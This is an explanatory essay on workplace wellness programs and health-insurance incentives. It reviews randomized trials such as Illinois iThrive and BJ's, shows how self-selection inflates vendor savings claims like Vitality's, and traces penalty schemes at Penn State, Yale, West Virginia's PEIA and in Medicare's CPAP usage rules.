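The data don't rule out that iThrive paid for itself. To break even on medical costs in the first year, it needed to save about $13 a month per person, which is well inside the 95 percent interval for that year. The case against savings of $3.27 per dollar spent also depends on the first-year results. Over the full 30 months, the 95 percent interval includes savings of up to $34 a month per person, or about $1,000 in total. If the second year cost as much as the first, savings of that size would be roughly $3.30 per dollar. But the interval also includes extra costs of up to $45 a month, and the best estimate is close to zero.

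Jones and colleagues also collected 112 estimates of effects on spending and absence from earlier studies, and 94 of them fell outside the Illinois study's 95 percent confidence intervals. Part of the explanation is that people who choose to join such programs differ from those who don't, which biases studies without random assignment. But the intervals also excluded 21 of the 22 estimates from earlier randomized trials, which self-selection can't explain. The researchers also found signs of publication bias, as studies without a significant result appeared only a third as likely to be published as those that found significant savings.

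### The BJ's Wholesale Club trial

University employees are better paid than most, and many work at desks. Song and Baicker tested a program at BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of warehouse stores in the eastern United States. Full-time hourly workers there earned about $25,000 a year and part-timers about $10,000, according to J-PAL's *Workplace Wellness Programs to Improve Employee Health Behaviors in the United States*. Dietitians led the program's eight modules, which covered subjects such as nutrition, exercise and stress. Employees typically got a $25 gift card for completing a module and could earn about $250 in all.

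The researchers randomly assigned whole worksites instead of individuals. If a cashier takes up walking at lunch and persuades two colleagues to join, a trial that put those colleagues in the control group would understate the program's effect. Assigning worksites keeps most of that influence within the program group. But people at one store resemble each other, so a trial of 4,000 workers at 20 stores gives less precise results than one that assigns 4,000 workers individually.

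*Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (2019) reports results after 18 months for 20 worksites with the program and 140 without, which together employed nearly 33,000 people. At the program sites, 69.8 percent of employees said they exercised regularly, compared with 61.9 percent at control sites, and 69.2 percent said they were actively managing their weight, compared with 54.7 percent. Both differences were statistically significant.

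The researchers found no significant effect on the other 27 survey measures, on 10 clinical measures such as blood pressure and body mass index, on 38 measures of medical spending and use, or on absence, job performance and how long employees stayed in their jobs.

Employees may have exercised more, but not enough to change their blood pressure or weight within 18 months, or the modules may have taught them which survey answers sound healthy. It is hard to tell, because fewer than half of the employees at these sites took part in the surveys and screenings. Either way, a staff survey would have given an employer a much more favorable view of the program than medical claims data would have.

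The three-year results were similar. By then, the researchers were comparing 25 worksites with the program to 135 without it, and the program had grown to 12 modules. MedCity News' *In another blow to workplace wellness programs* (2021) reported that about 28 percent of employees at the program sites had completed at least one module. Employees at those sites were still more likely to report healthy behavior, but the improvement was no larger than at 18 months. The two groups still did not differ significantly in clinical measures, medical spending, absence or job performance.

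Song and Baicker called the evidence "underwhelming" for companies that want to save money or improve chronic conditions, but they did not conclude that employers should drop the programs. They wrote that employees seemed to value the programs, so a company that wants to offer an attractive benefit might find one worth paying for.

### Paying people to quit smoking

Payments have worked better for smoking. Kevin Volpp, a physician and economist at the University of Pennsylvania, led a trial of 878 smokers employed by General Electric, reported in *A Randomized, Controlled Trial of Financial Incentives for Smoking Cessation* (2009). All of them received information about programs that help people quit, and half could also earn up to $750: $100 for completing such a program, $250 for quitting within six months and $400 for staying off cigarettes for another six. The researchers used biochemical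 tests to check that people had quit.

Nine to twelve months after enrolling, 14.7 percent of the paid group had stopped smoking, compared with 5.0 percent of the control group. At the last check, about six months later, the payments had ended and the rates had fallen to 9.4 and 3.6 percent. The paid group's quit rate was still more than twice as high, but in the step-counting trials, most gains were no longer significant within months of the last payment.

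The incentives were also fairly cheap for what they achieved, and the employer, the insurer and the smoker could all reasonably consider them a good deal. In the paid group, about 11 percent completed a program, 21 percent quit within six months and 14.7 percent stayed off cigarettes. These rates imply payments of about $12,200 for every 100 smokers who got the offer. An additional 5.8 people per 100 were still not smoking at the end, so the payments came to roughly $2,100 for each of them.

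Volpp's participants had agreed to join a study about smoking. An employer that makes the same offer to every smoker on its staff will reach many who don't want to quit. Scott Halpern, also at Pennsylvania, and colleagues studied this situation in *A Pragmatic Trial of E-Cigarettes, Incentives, and Drugs for Smoking Cessation* (2018). They enrolled about 6,000 smokers at 54 companies by default, and only 125 opted out.

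Smokers in the control group got information and motivational text messages. A second group also got free aids (nicotine replacement and drugs), and a third got free e-cigarettes. The last two groups got free aids and up to $600. One group earned the money as rewards for quitting, while the other started with a balance that shrank whenever they missed a milestone. The share who stayed off cigarettes for six months was 0.1 percent in the control group, 0.5 percent with free aids, 1.0 percent with free e-cigarettes, 2.0 percent with rewards and 2.9 percent with the shrinking balance. The difference between the two payment groups could be due to chance.

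Money therefore multiplied the quit rate, but even in the best group, 97 percent of smokers did not stay off cigarettes for six months. Only about 20 percent of participants actively engaged with the trial. Among those in the shrinking-balance group who did, the quit rate was 12.7 percent, close to the General Electric result. Willingness to take part probably accounts for much of the difference between the two trials' quit rates.

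### Premium discounts for weight loss

The success with smoking doesn't extend to every health goal. Employers often pay wellness rewards by reducing an employee's share of the insurance premium. Mitesh Patel, who led the Pennsylvania trial of gain, lottery and loss designs, tested this approach with colleagues in *Premium-Based Financial Incentives Did Not Promote Workplace Weight Loss* (2016). The participants were 197 employees with obesity, each with a goal of losing 5 percent of their weight.

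In one trial, one group could earn a $550 premium discount that began soon after they reached a weight-loss goal, and another could earn the same discount in the following year. A third could win money in a daily lottery. After 12 months, none of the three had lost significantly more weight than the control group, whose average weight had barely changed.

A premium discount is easy to overlook. Spread over 26 paychecks, $550 is about $21 per paycheck, on a line that many people never read. An employee who diets in March may get no reward until January. But the daily lottery was quick and separate from the paycheck, and it also failed, so the form of payment can't be the only problem. The trial had about 50 people in each group, so it could also have missed a modest benefit.

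Weight is harder to control than smoking in some ways. A smoker who has quit can pass the test, but someone who eats less for a month may still be far from a 5 percent loss.

### Were the programs too weak or too short?

Wellness vendors have argued that the two big trials tested weak programs. Jim Pshock, the founder of the vendor Bravo Wellness, told KFF Health News that incentives below $400 mostly pay people for things they were going to do anyway. BJ's offered about $250 and Illinois at most $350 in the first year, while the successful General Electric offer was worth $750. In a survey cited by Jones and colleagues, employers' programs cost an average of $693 per employee, well above the cost of iThrive. A more generous program might therefore have done better.

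But Patel's $550 incentive produced no significant weight loss, so offering more than $400 doesn't guarantee a result. The behavior an employer pays for seems to matter at least as much as the amount. Illinois and BJ's paid people to attend screenings and classes, and people attended them. General Electric paid mostly for verified abstinence from smoking, which has large and well-known effects on health.

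*Effectiveness and Cost-benefit Evaluation of a Comprehensive Workers' Health Surveillance Program* describes a trial of a more thorough program, with 305 workers at a Dutch meat processing company from 2012 to 2015. The trial used a stepped design, in which groups of workers started the program at different times, in random order, and served as controls until then. Sickness absence, productivity and workers' ability to do their jobs were all worse with the program, and the employer's costs rose. Because more workers were in the program as the trial went on, other changes at the company could look like effects of the program, and the researchers could not fully adjust for this in the last two periods. The results are weak evidence that the program did harm, but they don't support the idea that a comprehensive program must be worth its cost.

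The objection that the trials were too short is more persuasive for some outcomes than for others. Heart disease develops over decades, so a nutrition class is unlikely to prevent many heart attacks within three years. When the 18-month results from BJ's came out, Song and Baicker acknowledged that savings might take longer to appear (Los Angeles Times, 2019). But people can start going to the gym in their first week. In Illinois they didn't go more often, even after 30 months, and classes that leave habits unchanged seem unlikely to prevent disease later. Screening might still prevent disease by catching problems early, though two years of it brought no significant rise in diagnoses.

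Employers also have less financial reason to fund a program whose benefits take years to appear, because employees may have left by then. About 20 percent of the Illinois participants had left their jobs within 30 months. If a program prevents a stroke 15 years later, the employee benefits, but the saving may go to another employer or to Medicare.

A better argument, I think, is that the programs were too broad.

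A program for everyone spends much of its budget on people who are already healthy, and an editorial published alongside the BJ's results suggested focusing on higher-risk workers. SHRM (2021), an association for human resources professionals, pointed to a British trial in which people with early type 2 diabetes followed a strict diet with regular help from a nurse or dietitian. After two years, 53 participants were in remission. The trial provided intensive medical care arranged through family doctors, which is very different from giving workers a gift card for attending a cooking demonstration.

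SHRM also cited a 2014 study of PepsiCo's programs by the research organization RAND. It found that helping employees manage chronic diseases lowered costs significantly, but encouraging healthier lifestyles might not. The study did not assign employees at random, so it is less reliable than the trials. Targeting employees with chronic diseases requires someone to know who is ill. SHRM advises employers to leave this outreach to insurers or outside vendors, because employees' health information is confidential.

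## Who joins these programs, and how selection inflates their results

Companies that sell wellness programs often compare people who take part with people who don't. Brooks Tingle, the head of the life insurer John Hancock, told a committee of Congress that Vitality members take twice as many steps as the average American (Tingle 2025). John Hancock gives premium discounts to customers who earn enough Vitality points, so someone who already runs three times a week has much more reason to buy a policy than someone who hates exercise. Many of these members probably walked more than other Americans before they joined.

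### Two parts of the gap

*Selection* is a systematic difference between those who join a program and those who do not. It is easy to separate from the program's effect on paper. Let *J*₁ be the average outcome of the people who joined, *J*₀ the average they would have had without the program, and *N*₀ the average of the people who stayed out. Then:

*J*₁ − *N*₀ = (*J*₁ − *J*₀) + (*J*₀ − *N*₀)

The left side is the gap a vendor can see. The first bracket is the program's causal effect on those who joined, and the second is selection, the gap that would have existed without the program. Suppose joiners walk 7,500 steps a day and everyone else walks 5,000. If the joiners would have walked 7,000 without the program, it added 500 steps, and the other 2,000 steps of the gap come from selection. A vendor that advertised the whole gap as the program's effect would overstate that effect by a factor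 of five.

Nobody can observe *J*₀, because the joiners did join. Records from before the program give a rough estimate, as long as joiners and non-joiners would have changed in the same way without the program. A randomized control group gives a better estimate, because it includes people who would have joined if offered the program. The Illinois trial had both earlier records and a randomized control group.

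### Who joined in Illinois

Jones and colleagues found that in the 13 months before the program began, employees who later completed the first screening and questionnaire had spent $115 a month less on medical care than those who did not. The gap was about a quarter of average spending, which was $479 a month. The evidence for this gap is fairly strong, though it weakens somewhat after adjusting for the number of comparisons the researchers made.

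The participants were also more athletic. The paper's figures imply that about 16 percent of them had run in an organized local race in the previous three years, compared with 7 percent of non-participants. Participants had also used the campus gym on about two more days a year than non-participants. About 21 percent of participants were in the lowest quarter of the pay scale, compared with 28 percent of non-participants.

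Participants came disproportionately from the middle of the range of medical spending. Employees with no medical spending were less likely to take part, and so were those with bills above about $2,300 a month. Participants' average spending was lower because the people with the largest bills mostly stayed away. Pay followed a similar pattern, with fewer participants at the very top and at the bottom.

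The trial does not show why people stayed out. An employee who never goes to a doctor may not see the point of a screening, and one being treated for cancer may not want another appointment. Time probably mattered too, since employees who worked more than 50 hours a week were less likely to join.

Some selection had happened even earlier, because only people who answered the researchers' first survey could get the offer. The 7,625 employees who didn't answer had been spending $579 a month, about $100 more than those who did.

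### The same program compared in two ways

Jones and colleagues then evaluated the program as a vendor might, by comparing participants with non-participants, and checked the results against those from the randomized groups. To estimate the effect on participants using the randomized groups, they essentially took the difference in average outcomes between everyone offered the program and the control group, and divided it by the share of those offered it who took part. This assumes that the offer had no effect on people who declined it.

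| Outcome in the first year | Participants compared with non-participants | Randomized estimate for participants |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | $137 lower | $18 higher |
| Days at the campus gym per year | 3.5 more | 0.1 fewer |
| Share who ran in a local race | 5.9 points higher | 0.3 points higher |
| Share who left their job | 8.0 points lower | 2.2 points lower |

All four differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column is. An employer with only the participant comparison would have concluded that iThrive cut medical bills, got people exercising and kept them from quitting. But people who expect to leave soon have little reason to sit through a health screening, so participants could have quit less often even if the program had no effect on retention.

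With these figures, the formula becomes −$137 = $18 + (−$155). Selection would then account for $155 a month, which is reasonably close to the $115 gap in the earlier records, given how much medical spending varies.

Analysts who can't randomize usually try to remove selection by adjusting for known differences between participants and nonparticipants. Jones and colleagues tried this with a statistical method that could draw on many details about each employee, including earlier spending, age, sex, pay, smoking, exercise and self-rated health. The apparent saving shrank only from $137 to $104 a month. The randomized estimate, with similar adjustments, was an extra cost of $52 a month, so the adjustments had missed most of what made participants cheaper to insure. The $104 saving falls just outside the randomized estimate's 99 percent confidence interval, although the saving has a wide margin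 of error of its own.

### How selection alone could pay an employer

A program that improves nobody's health can still save an employer money if it attracts or keeps employees who cost less to insure. Jones and colleagues calculated how many such employees this would take.

About 39 percent of eligible staff joined the study, and 56 percent of those offered the program took part, which would amount to about 218 participants for every 1,000 employees. At $271 each, they would cost the employer about $59,000 a year. Participants' medical bills were $1,658 a year lower than those of non-participants. Each time an employee of the participating kind replaced one of the other kind, the employer would save $1,658 but spend another $271 on the program, for a net gain of $1,387. It would therefore break even with about 43 replacements per 1,000 employees, or 4.3 percent of the workforce:

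0.39 × 0.56 × $271 / ($1,658 − $271) ≈ 0.043

This result depends heavily on the $1,658 estimate, which is uncertain. If the true difference were half as large, the employer would need to raise the share of employees who are the kind who participate by almost 11 percentage points.

The saving would also go only to the employer. The colleague with high medical bills who took a job elsewhere would still have those bills, and another employer's plan would pay them. Jones and colleagues note that the calculation gives firms a reason to offer wellness programs but does not imply that society benefits.

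In Illinois, there was no sign that this happened through retention. Offering the program made almost no difference to how many employees had left after 30 months. The confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 2.4 percentage points or more, well below the 4.3 needed. The program could still have helped the university recruit healthier people, but the trial couldn't test that because everyone in it already worked there.

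### Who pays for a premium discount

Selection also determines who pays for a reward. Outside funders paid for the Illinois rewards, so no employee's premium had to rise. But an employer that offers premium discounts can fund them by raising everyone's premium.

Suppose 56 out of 100 employees join a program and each gets $500 off their annual premium. The discounts cost the employer $28,000, which it recovers by adding $280 to each of the 100 premiums. Each employee who joins saves a net $220, and each of the other 44 pays $280 more. The employer breaks even but moves $12,320 from the employees who didn't join to those who did, even if nobody's health changes.

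If participation follows the Illinois pattern, about 49 percent of the lowest-paid quarter will join, and about 58 percent of everyone else. The lowest-paid quarter will then lose about $35 each on average, and the rest will gain about $11. These averages are small, but a janitor who works nights and misses the screening pays the full $280, as does a colleague who is too ill to attend.

There would be a reasonable case for accepting some of this if the program prevented illness, because later premiums could then rise more slowly, which would also benefit people who never joined. But the Illinois trial did not find an effect on health.

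### Vitality's savings claims

Vitality used several kinds of comparison to promote its AI platform to American employers in September 2026. Randall reported that clients whose staff engaged with Vitality's model had 4 percent lower claims costs and a 180 percent return on their spending. Members who reached a higher status in the program had 15 percent lower claims costs after adjustment for risk.

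The 4 percent figure is older than the AI platform. In a March 2026 release, Vitality attributed it to an impact study it had published two years earlier, which used data from 2018 to 2022. Vitality only began sending AI-driven personalized actions in June 2025, so an employer can't use the figure to judge what the language model adds.

A study reported by Vitality (2024) covered about 40,000 people at five large employers. Analysts matched highly engaged members with less engaged ones of similar age, gender, location, relationship to the policyholder and number of chronic conditions. The highly engaged members cost $462 less a year, which works out to a 4 percent saving when spread across everyone registered with the program.

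That $462 still includes any selection that the matching failed to remove. The listed matching characteristics do not include earlier spending, pay or exercise habits. In Illinois, the researchers adjusted for all of these and still found an apparent saving of $104 a month, or about $1,250 a year, while the randomized comparison showed none. Selection could therefore easily produce a gap of $462. Illness or injury can also reduce engagement. For example, a member who breaks a hip stops logging workouts just as their hospital spending rises.

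The choice of employers may also have inflated the results. Vitality reported when it released the study that the employers were in their seventh to tenth years with the program in 2022. An employer that saw no benefit would have had plenty of time to cancel before then.

Vitality could still be right about a 4 percent saving. That would have been about $26 a month in Illinois, where the 30-month results are consistent with savings of up to $34. A trial of that size would probably have missed the effect.

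The return is harder to interpret because Vitality describes it both as 180 percent and as 1.8 times. If the study divided savings by costs, each dollar spent saved $1.80, which most investors would call an 80 percent return.

Outside actuaries at Arbital Health reviewed these figures and found that the methods for estimating savings were consistent with industry best practice and that the calculations were reasonable. This gives buyers some assurance about the arithmetic, but a review of a matched comparison can't show how the engaged members would have fared without the program. Vitality argues that the study may understate the savings because it compared highly engaged members with less engaged ones rather than with people who did nothing. That is true if engagement causes the savings, but if healthier people simply engage more, a comparison with inactive people would widen the gap without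 anyone having saved more.

The Validation Institute, which assesses health vendors' claims, endorsed the figure of 15 percent. Vitality members earn points for workouts, health checks and other activities, and rise from Bronze to Silver, Gold and Platinum. The Validation Institute's *Vitality Group* calls this status a "credible risk classifier/segmentation tool" and reports that members with higher status have lower medical claims later. Status can predict lower claims without causing them, so this finding does not show that raising members' status would save an employer money.

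Vitality (2025) went further when it announced the endorsement. It described members' movement from low to high status as a source of measurable value and suggested that employers could tie premiums or copays to status. A payer that wants to set prices can use a good predictor of costs whether or not the program changes anyone's behavior. That question matters a great deal to members, because someone with a chronic illness might work hard for a higher status without becoming any cheaper to insure. A brochure for British advisers gives an even larger gap of 28 percent, based on Vitality's comparison of the average claims of Platinum and Bronze members.

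Vitality reports that people in its steps program went from about 4,900 steps a day to 6,900. This comparison follows the same people over time, which removes fixed differences between members and non-members. But it leaves out anyone who quit within five weeks, and people whose steps were not increasing may have been the first to quit. The reported gain is more than three times the average in the randomized trials of financial incentives. The starting counts may also be unusually low. If the software offers the program to members whose recent counts are low, it will pick some who have just had the flu or a busy month, and their steps would have recovered anyway. The better the software detects these temporary drops, the more the recovery will inflate its before-and-after figures.

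Vitality also says that members who received personalized recommendations were 1.4 times as likely to be screened for colorectal cancer. If the recommendations caused the difference, they could save lives, and both the payer and the members would have good reason to want them. Vitality could easily test this by withholding the recommendation from a random tenth of eligible members for a few months, comparing screening rates, and then sending it to that tenth too.

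Testing the savings would take longer, and the Society of Actuaries notes that the necessary data are hard to collect. A large employer could still offer the platform to a random half of its staff in the first year or two and to the other half later. It would then compare the claims of everyone in each half, whether or not they engaged with the platform. If medical bills vary as much as they did in Illinois, a trial would need roughly 15,000 to 20,000 people for a good chance of detecting a 4 percent saving. The largest employer in Vitality's own study had more than that, with 32,400 eligible members.

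### Monitored driving

Selection and a real change in behavior can occur together. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) measured both, using a large American car insurer's records on more than a million drivers. New customers could get a small discount for agreeing to plug in a device that recorded mileage, night driving, high speed and hard braking for up to six months. A good driving score lowered their later premiums, and a bad one could raise them. Only about 10 to 20 percent of drivers completed the monitoring.

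During the first six months, those drivers made 0.014 fewer claims each than unmonitored drivers with similar characteristics. That is a big difference, since the average was only about 0.05 claims. On its own, this comparison has the same weakness as Vitality's, because safe drivers had the most to gain from agreeing to be monitored.

But monitoring ended after the first term, and the insurer continued to record the customers' claims. After drivers returned the device, their claims rose by about 0.009 per driver relative to the trend among unmonitored drivers. Jin and Vasserman concluded that people had driven more safely while they were monitored, and that this explained 64 percent of the original gap. Selection accounted for the remaining 0.005, so in the formula's terms, −0.014 = −0.009 + (−0.005). Most drivers had the device for only part of the six months, and the researchers estimated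 that a full term of monitoring would have reduced their claims by about 30 percent.

This was not a randomized trial, so the result depends on the assumption that the two groups would have followed similar trends without monitoring. Jin and Vasserman checked this by repeating the comparison over later periods, when nobody was monitored, and found no such change. Their method would also count any lasting improvement as selection. If some drivers learned from the device to brake earlier and kept doing so after monitoring ended, the true effect of monitoring was larger than 64 percent of the gap.

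Car insurance suits this kind of study unusually well because speeding can cause a crash the same day, while a year without exercise may not lead to a medical bill for decades. The sensor also records behavior that leads fairly directly to claims.

The insurer and its drivers both gained from this program. Jin and Vasserman estimated their combined gain at about $13 a year per customer, mostly from safer driving. The estimate accounts for customers' dislike of being monitored, which trackers' advertisements tend to leave out. On average, customers disliked it as much as losing $93, perhaps partly because of the lost privacy and the extra effort of driving carefully.

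That dislike helps explain why so few people joined, and it makes a refusal weaker evidence that a driver is risky. Unmonitored drivers were somewhat riskier on average, but many were safe drivers who did not want a device in the car. The worst-scoring fifth of monitored drivers went on to make about 40 percent more claims than the drivers who had never agreed to monitoring.

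## How rewards become penalties and conditions of coverage

The car insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied gave drivers a discount for using a monitoring device, but could raise their bill six months later if they drove badly. Employers and health insurers have also moved from rewards to penalties, though several have backed down.

### Four steps

| Step | What triggers it | Who decides | Why a payer would take it |
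|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for joining | A completed questionnaire or screening | The payer sets the sum and a vendor records who took part | Few people join for nothing |
| Payment for results | A step count, blood pressure reading or driving score | The payer sets the target and software usually checks it | Taking part may not improve health or cut costs |
| Charge for declining | A missed deadline or target | The payer, sometimes after bargaining with a union | A charge brings in money, and people dislike losses more than they like equal gains |
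| Loss of coverage or of standing at work | Too little use of a device, or repeated failure to meet a target | An insurer applying its coverage rules, or a manager | The payer stops spending on things that people don't use |

Few programs go through these steps in order. Pennsylvania State University started with a charge for declining to participate, and Medicare made coverage of one device depend on its use without ever offering a reward. At Penn State, at Yale and in West Virginia, the penalties were all financial, and nobody's job depended on their health data.

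A reward for some customers can also work as a penalty for the others. Suppose an insurer charges $1,000 a year and gives active customers 15 percent off. It would collect the same money by charging $850 and adding a $150 surcharge for inactive customers. The discount sounds kinder, but the insurer chooses which price to call normal. If it raises the full price to $1,200 the next year and keeps the discount, active customers will pay $1,020, more than inactive customers paid the year before.

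### John Hancock's life insurance

John Hancock sold its first life insurance policy with an activity program in 2015 and extended the model to all its life policies in September 2018. The World Economic Forum's *No Fitbit, no insurance* (2018) carried a Reuters report that the company would sell only "interactive" policies, which track health data through wearables and smartphones. The headline suggested that people without a tracker would have to buy insurance elsewhere. A blog post about the same report, *John Hancock will include fitness tracking in all life insurance policies*, was later updated to say that it had caused a lot of misunderstanding.

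John Hancock (2018) announced that every policy would come with Vitality GO, a free app that set health goals and gave shopping discounts to people who reached them. For $2 a month, customers could get Vitality PLUS, which took up to 15 percent off their premiums for exercise, healthy eating and regular checkups. Customers who ignored the app would miss the discounts but keep their insurance.

One of the company's earlier offers came closer to a penalty. Buyers of term policies worth at least $2 million could get an Apple Watch for $25 plus tax, then make monthly payments for two years that depended on how many workouts they completed (John Hancock, 2017). This resembles the loss design in the Pennsylvania trial because customers already had the watch when they were billed for an idle month.

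John Hancock now advertises savings of up to 25 percent with PLUS. The larger discount helps people who exercise, but it also widens the gap between their premiums and everyone else's. Some term policies include the cost of PLUS in the price, so a buyer who never records a workout still pays for the program.

### Penn State's surcharge

Penn State pays its employees' medical claims from its own funds. In 2013 it expected to spend $217 million over the coming year, about 13 percent more than the year before. Penn State's *'Take Care of Your Health' initiative announced ahead of open enrollment* (2013) told employees that they would have to fill in an online health profile, attend a screening and certify that they would have a physical exam. Spouses or partners would have to complete the profile and certification. Anyone who didn't comply would pay $100 a month from January 2014.

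The university promised that the results would not affect anyone's premium, so an employee with high cholesterol would pay nothing extra. But even healthy employees would pay an extra $1,200 a year if they declined to answer the questions because they found them too personal.

Staff objected to the storage of their medical data, to invasive questions and to the surcharge, which some called coercive. Penn State (2013) suspended the surcharge on September 18, before anyone had paid it, and promised a task force to advise on the program. The administration rejected a one-year moratorium on the other changes to the health plan, saying it could not afford to wait. It also kept separate surcharges for smokers and for spouses who could get insurance elsewhere.

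About a week later, the university replaced the penalty with a reward. According to Penn State's *Employees who participate in wellness program to be rewarded* (2013), employees who completed the steps would receive $100, or $150 if their spouse or partner took part too. They could delete their online health account if they were worried about privacy, but would then lose the reward.

About 10,000 people had taken part by the time the surcharge was suspended. They had all signed up while facing a $1,200 charge, so we can't infer how many would have joined for a $100 reward. An employer might prefer a penalty partly because paying 10,000 people $100 each costs $1 million, whereas a surcharge costs the employer nothing and raises money from everyone who refuses.

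### Yale's weekly fee

Yale's penalty lasted longer, perhaps because two unions had agreed to it. Under contracts signed in 2017, clerical, technical, service and maintenance workers and their spouses had to have checkups and screenings suited to their age, such as mammograms and colonoscopies. From November 2018, Yale deducted $25 a week, or $1,300 a year, from the paychecks of those who didn't take part.

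According to Yale University's *Defendant's Answer to the First Amended Complaint* (2019), a company called HealthMine checked compliance by monitoring who took part. It also identified employees with chronic health risks and passed some of their information to another vendor, Trestle Tree, which matched them with a health coach. These employees then also had to complete at least three hours of coaching a year. An employee with poorly controlled diabetes therefore had to do more than a healthy colleague to avoid the same fee.

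Employees could avoid paying by opting back in, which they could do each quarter, or by having a clinician certify that a test was medically inadvisable. The *Memorandum of Agreement* (2022) between Yale University and Locals 34 and 35 sent unresolved problems to a joint board of managers and union leaders, which gave employees a better route for complaints than most insurance customers have. However, these protections did not help someone who was medically able to have a test but didn't want it. A payroll deduction could also show the employer who had not complied, even with outside vendors handling the medical details.

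Three employees sued Yale in 2019, arguing that they couldn't realistically afford to refuse, so their participation wasn't voluntary, as federal law required it to be. Yale replied that the unions had accepted the program and that each worker had made a free choice. It also noted that the police union's contract had no such fee but required higher contributions to health coverage. That supports Yale's view that the fee was part of a bargain, but an employee who preferred the police officers' terms could not choose them.

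Yale stopped collecting the fee in May 2020 and later settled the lawsuit for $1.29 million. People who had paid the fee would get back about half of it, according to an estimate reported by Shaak in *Yale University Hit with Class Action Over Wellness Program's Mandatory Opt-Out Fees*. Those who had attended coaching would receive $225. HealthMine also had to stop sending data to Trestle Tree for coaching referrals. AARP (2022) reported that a judge approved the deal on November 22, 2022. AARP's foundation represented the workers and called the result an example for other employers. Yale said it wanted to avoid expensive litigation, and the court never decided whether the fee was lawful.

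Yale could charge the fee again. It agreed not to for four years, a period that ended in November 2026 if it began with the judge's approval. The 2022 contract, which runs until January 2027, includes the $25 fee and a formula for changing it. If the two sides can't agree on a new amount, the fee rises or falls by the same percentage as the full premium. In 2022, the fee would have been five times the $5 a week that an employee contributed for individual coverage under Yale's own health plan.

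### West Virginia's moving target

West Virginia's Public Employees Insurance Agency (PEIA), which insures teachers and other public employees, tightened the requirements of its Healthy Tomorrows program in steps. West Virginia University's *PEIA Healthy Tomorrows Initiative* describes a three-year plan in which members first had to name a primary care doctor, then know their blood pressure and other health measures, and finally bring certain measures into an acceptable range. Missing any year's requirement added $500 to the member's deductible the following plan year.

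The first two requirements had a sensible medical purpose. Earlier screenings had shown that many members didn't know measurements such as their blood pressure, and a doctor who finds high blood pressure early can treat it before it causes a stroke. The penalty was harder to defend because a higher deductible costs nothing to a healthy person who never sees a doctor, while someone who needs an operation pays the full $500.

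For the fourth year, PEIA hired the insurer Humana to run Go365, a points program that could use data from trackers. Members who didn't earn 3,000 points by May 15 each year would face the $500 addition to their deductible and another $25 a month in premiums, up to $800 a year in total. PEIA's *Benefit Coordinator Quarterly Workshop* (2018) called the program "slowly progressive".

A new member could reach the 3,000-point target without exercising or having any healthy readings. A screening earned 2,000 points whatever the results, a health questionnaire earned 500, and completing the questionnaire for the first time earned another 500. In later years, members could replace that first-time bonus with their first recorded workout of the year, which earned 750. People who couldn't get their blood pressure into range would have found Go365 easier to satisfy than the rule it replaced.

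Software awarded the activity points. According to its user instructions, Go365 checked a person's Fitbit account, gave points for the steps it found and checked again several hours later for changes. PEIA promised adaptations for disabled members and another way to take part for those without internet access.

Many members were furious anyway. West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *What Would 'Fixing' PEIA Really Look Like* reported that people saw the questions about weight, eating and stress as an invasion of privacy. Other proposed changes to the health plan would cost some families far more. Jennifer McCallister, a teacher married to another teacher, expected their monthly premium to rise from $189 to $517.

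On January 29, 2018, the governor announced that Go365 would be voluntary, with no penalties. *Gov. Justice recommends changes to PEIA's Go365* (West Virginia Governor's Office, 2018) said that dropping the $25 charge would have a "minimal financial impact." The teachers' strike came afterward, so it didn't end the penalties, but Boothe reported that teachers' unrest was already spreading when the governor dropped them. The strike lasted nine days, and health insurance remained as important an issue as pay, according to the state encyclopedia e-WV.

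PEIA ended its contract with Go365 that spring. The IRS had ruled that gift cards and similar rewards were taxable income, which created reporting problems for PEIA. PEIA considered removing the rewards but concluded that a voluntary program without them "would not be worth the investment" (PEIA, 2018).

After Go365 was canceled, the agency went back to its older program and again required members to have blood pressure and other readings within range, or a doctor's certificate that they couldn't meet the targets for a clinical reason. Members who did neither would face the extra $500 deductible. In December 2018, the agency's finance board suspended that requirement, and PEIA (2019) promised to destroy the forms members had already sent in.

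Between July 2014 and December 2018, West Virginia's Public Employees Insurance Agency (PEIA) required members to name a doctor, went on to require blood test results within a set range, and then dropped both requirements. PEIA now offers members up to $300 a year through Personify Health for screenings, questionnaires and recorded activity, and says the program doesn't affect premiums or eligibility.

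### Breathing machines that report to the insurer

People with sleep apnea often use a continuous positive airway pressure machine, or CPAP, which blows air through a mask to keep the airway open at night. The machines work well for many people but can be noisy and uncomfortable, and about a third of patients don't use them as directed. Most new machines can record their use and send the data automatically.

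Medicare first pays for a positive airway pressure machine for a three-month trial. To keep the coverage, a patient must use the machine for at least four hours a night on at least 21 of 30 consecutive nights during the trial. According to CGS Medicare's *Positive Airway Pressure (PAP)* (2013), a clinician must also see the patient after the first month, confirm that the symptoms have improved and review the machine's data.

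A patient who uses the machine for four hours on each of 21 nights meets the threshold with 84 hours of treatment, while one who uses it for seven hours on each of 20 nights fails despite getting 140. CGS Medicare also says the four hours must be continuous apart from short breaks, such as a trip to the bathroom. A patient who sleeps for three hours, lies awake for two with the mask off and then sleeps for another three may therefore get no credit for the night, despite using the machine for six hours.

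People who fail can try again, but they first need another clinical evaluation and a repeat sleep study in a facility, according to Noridian Medicare's *Clinician Checklist for Positive Airway Pressure (PAP) Devices*. A night in a sleep clinic may be difficult for someone who cares for a sick spouse. Medicare sets no limit on the number of attempts, but the machine's supplier can't bill Medicare for further rental until the patient meets the target.

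Private insurers adopted similar rules. ProPublica's *You Snooze, You Lose* describes Tony Schmidt, a technology specialist in Texas who discovered that his new machine was sending nightly data to its manufacturer, his supplier and his insurer. He returned it and went back to an older model whose removable data card he could take to his doctor. Blue Cross Blue Shield said monitoring patients and denying payment for unused machines was standard practice.

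Eric Umansky, an editor at ProPublica, was prescribed a new mask for his CPAP machine, but his supplier told him that UnitedHealthcare might not pay for it because he had used the machine for only three and a half hours one night and three hours another. He was using it less because he needed the new mask. A person reviewing the case could have learned that in a short phone call, but the supplier had to follow the insurer's rule to get paid. UnitedHealthcare said it used the data only to verify that patients were using their machines.

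It is reasonable for insurers to check whether patients use their machines. A machine costs $400 to $800, which is wasted if it goes unused, and a patient who can't tolerate it may do better with another, cheaper treatment. Many insurers also pay by the month, so they can stop paying when the patient stops using the machine. Monthly payments can be expensive for patients who haven't met their deductible. Alan Levy, a lawyer in New Jersey, faced 15 payments of $104, or $1,560, for a machine that he found online for about $500. He sued the supplier, which let him keep the machine for $600.

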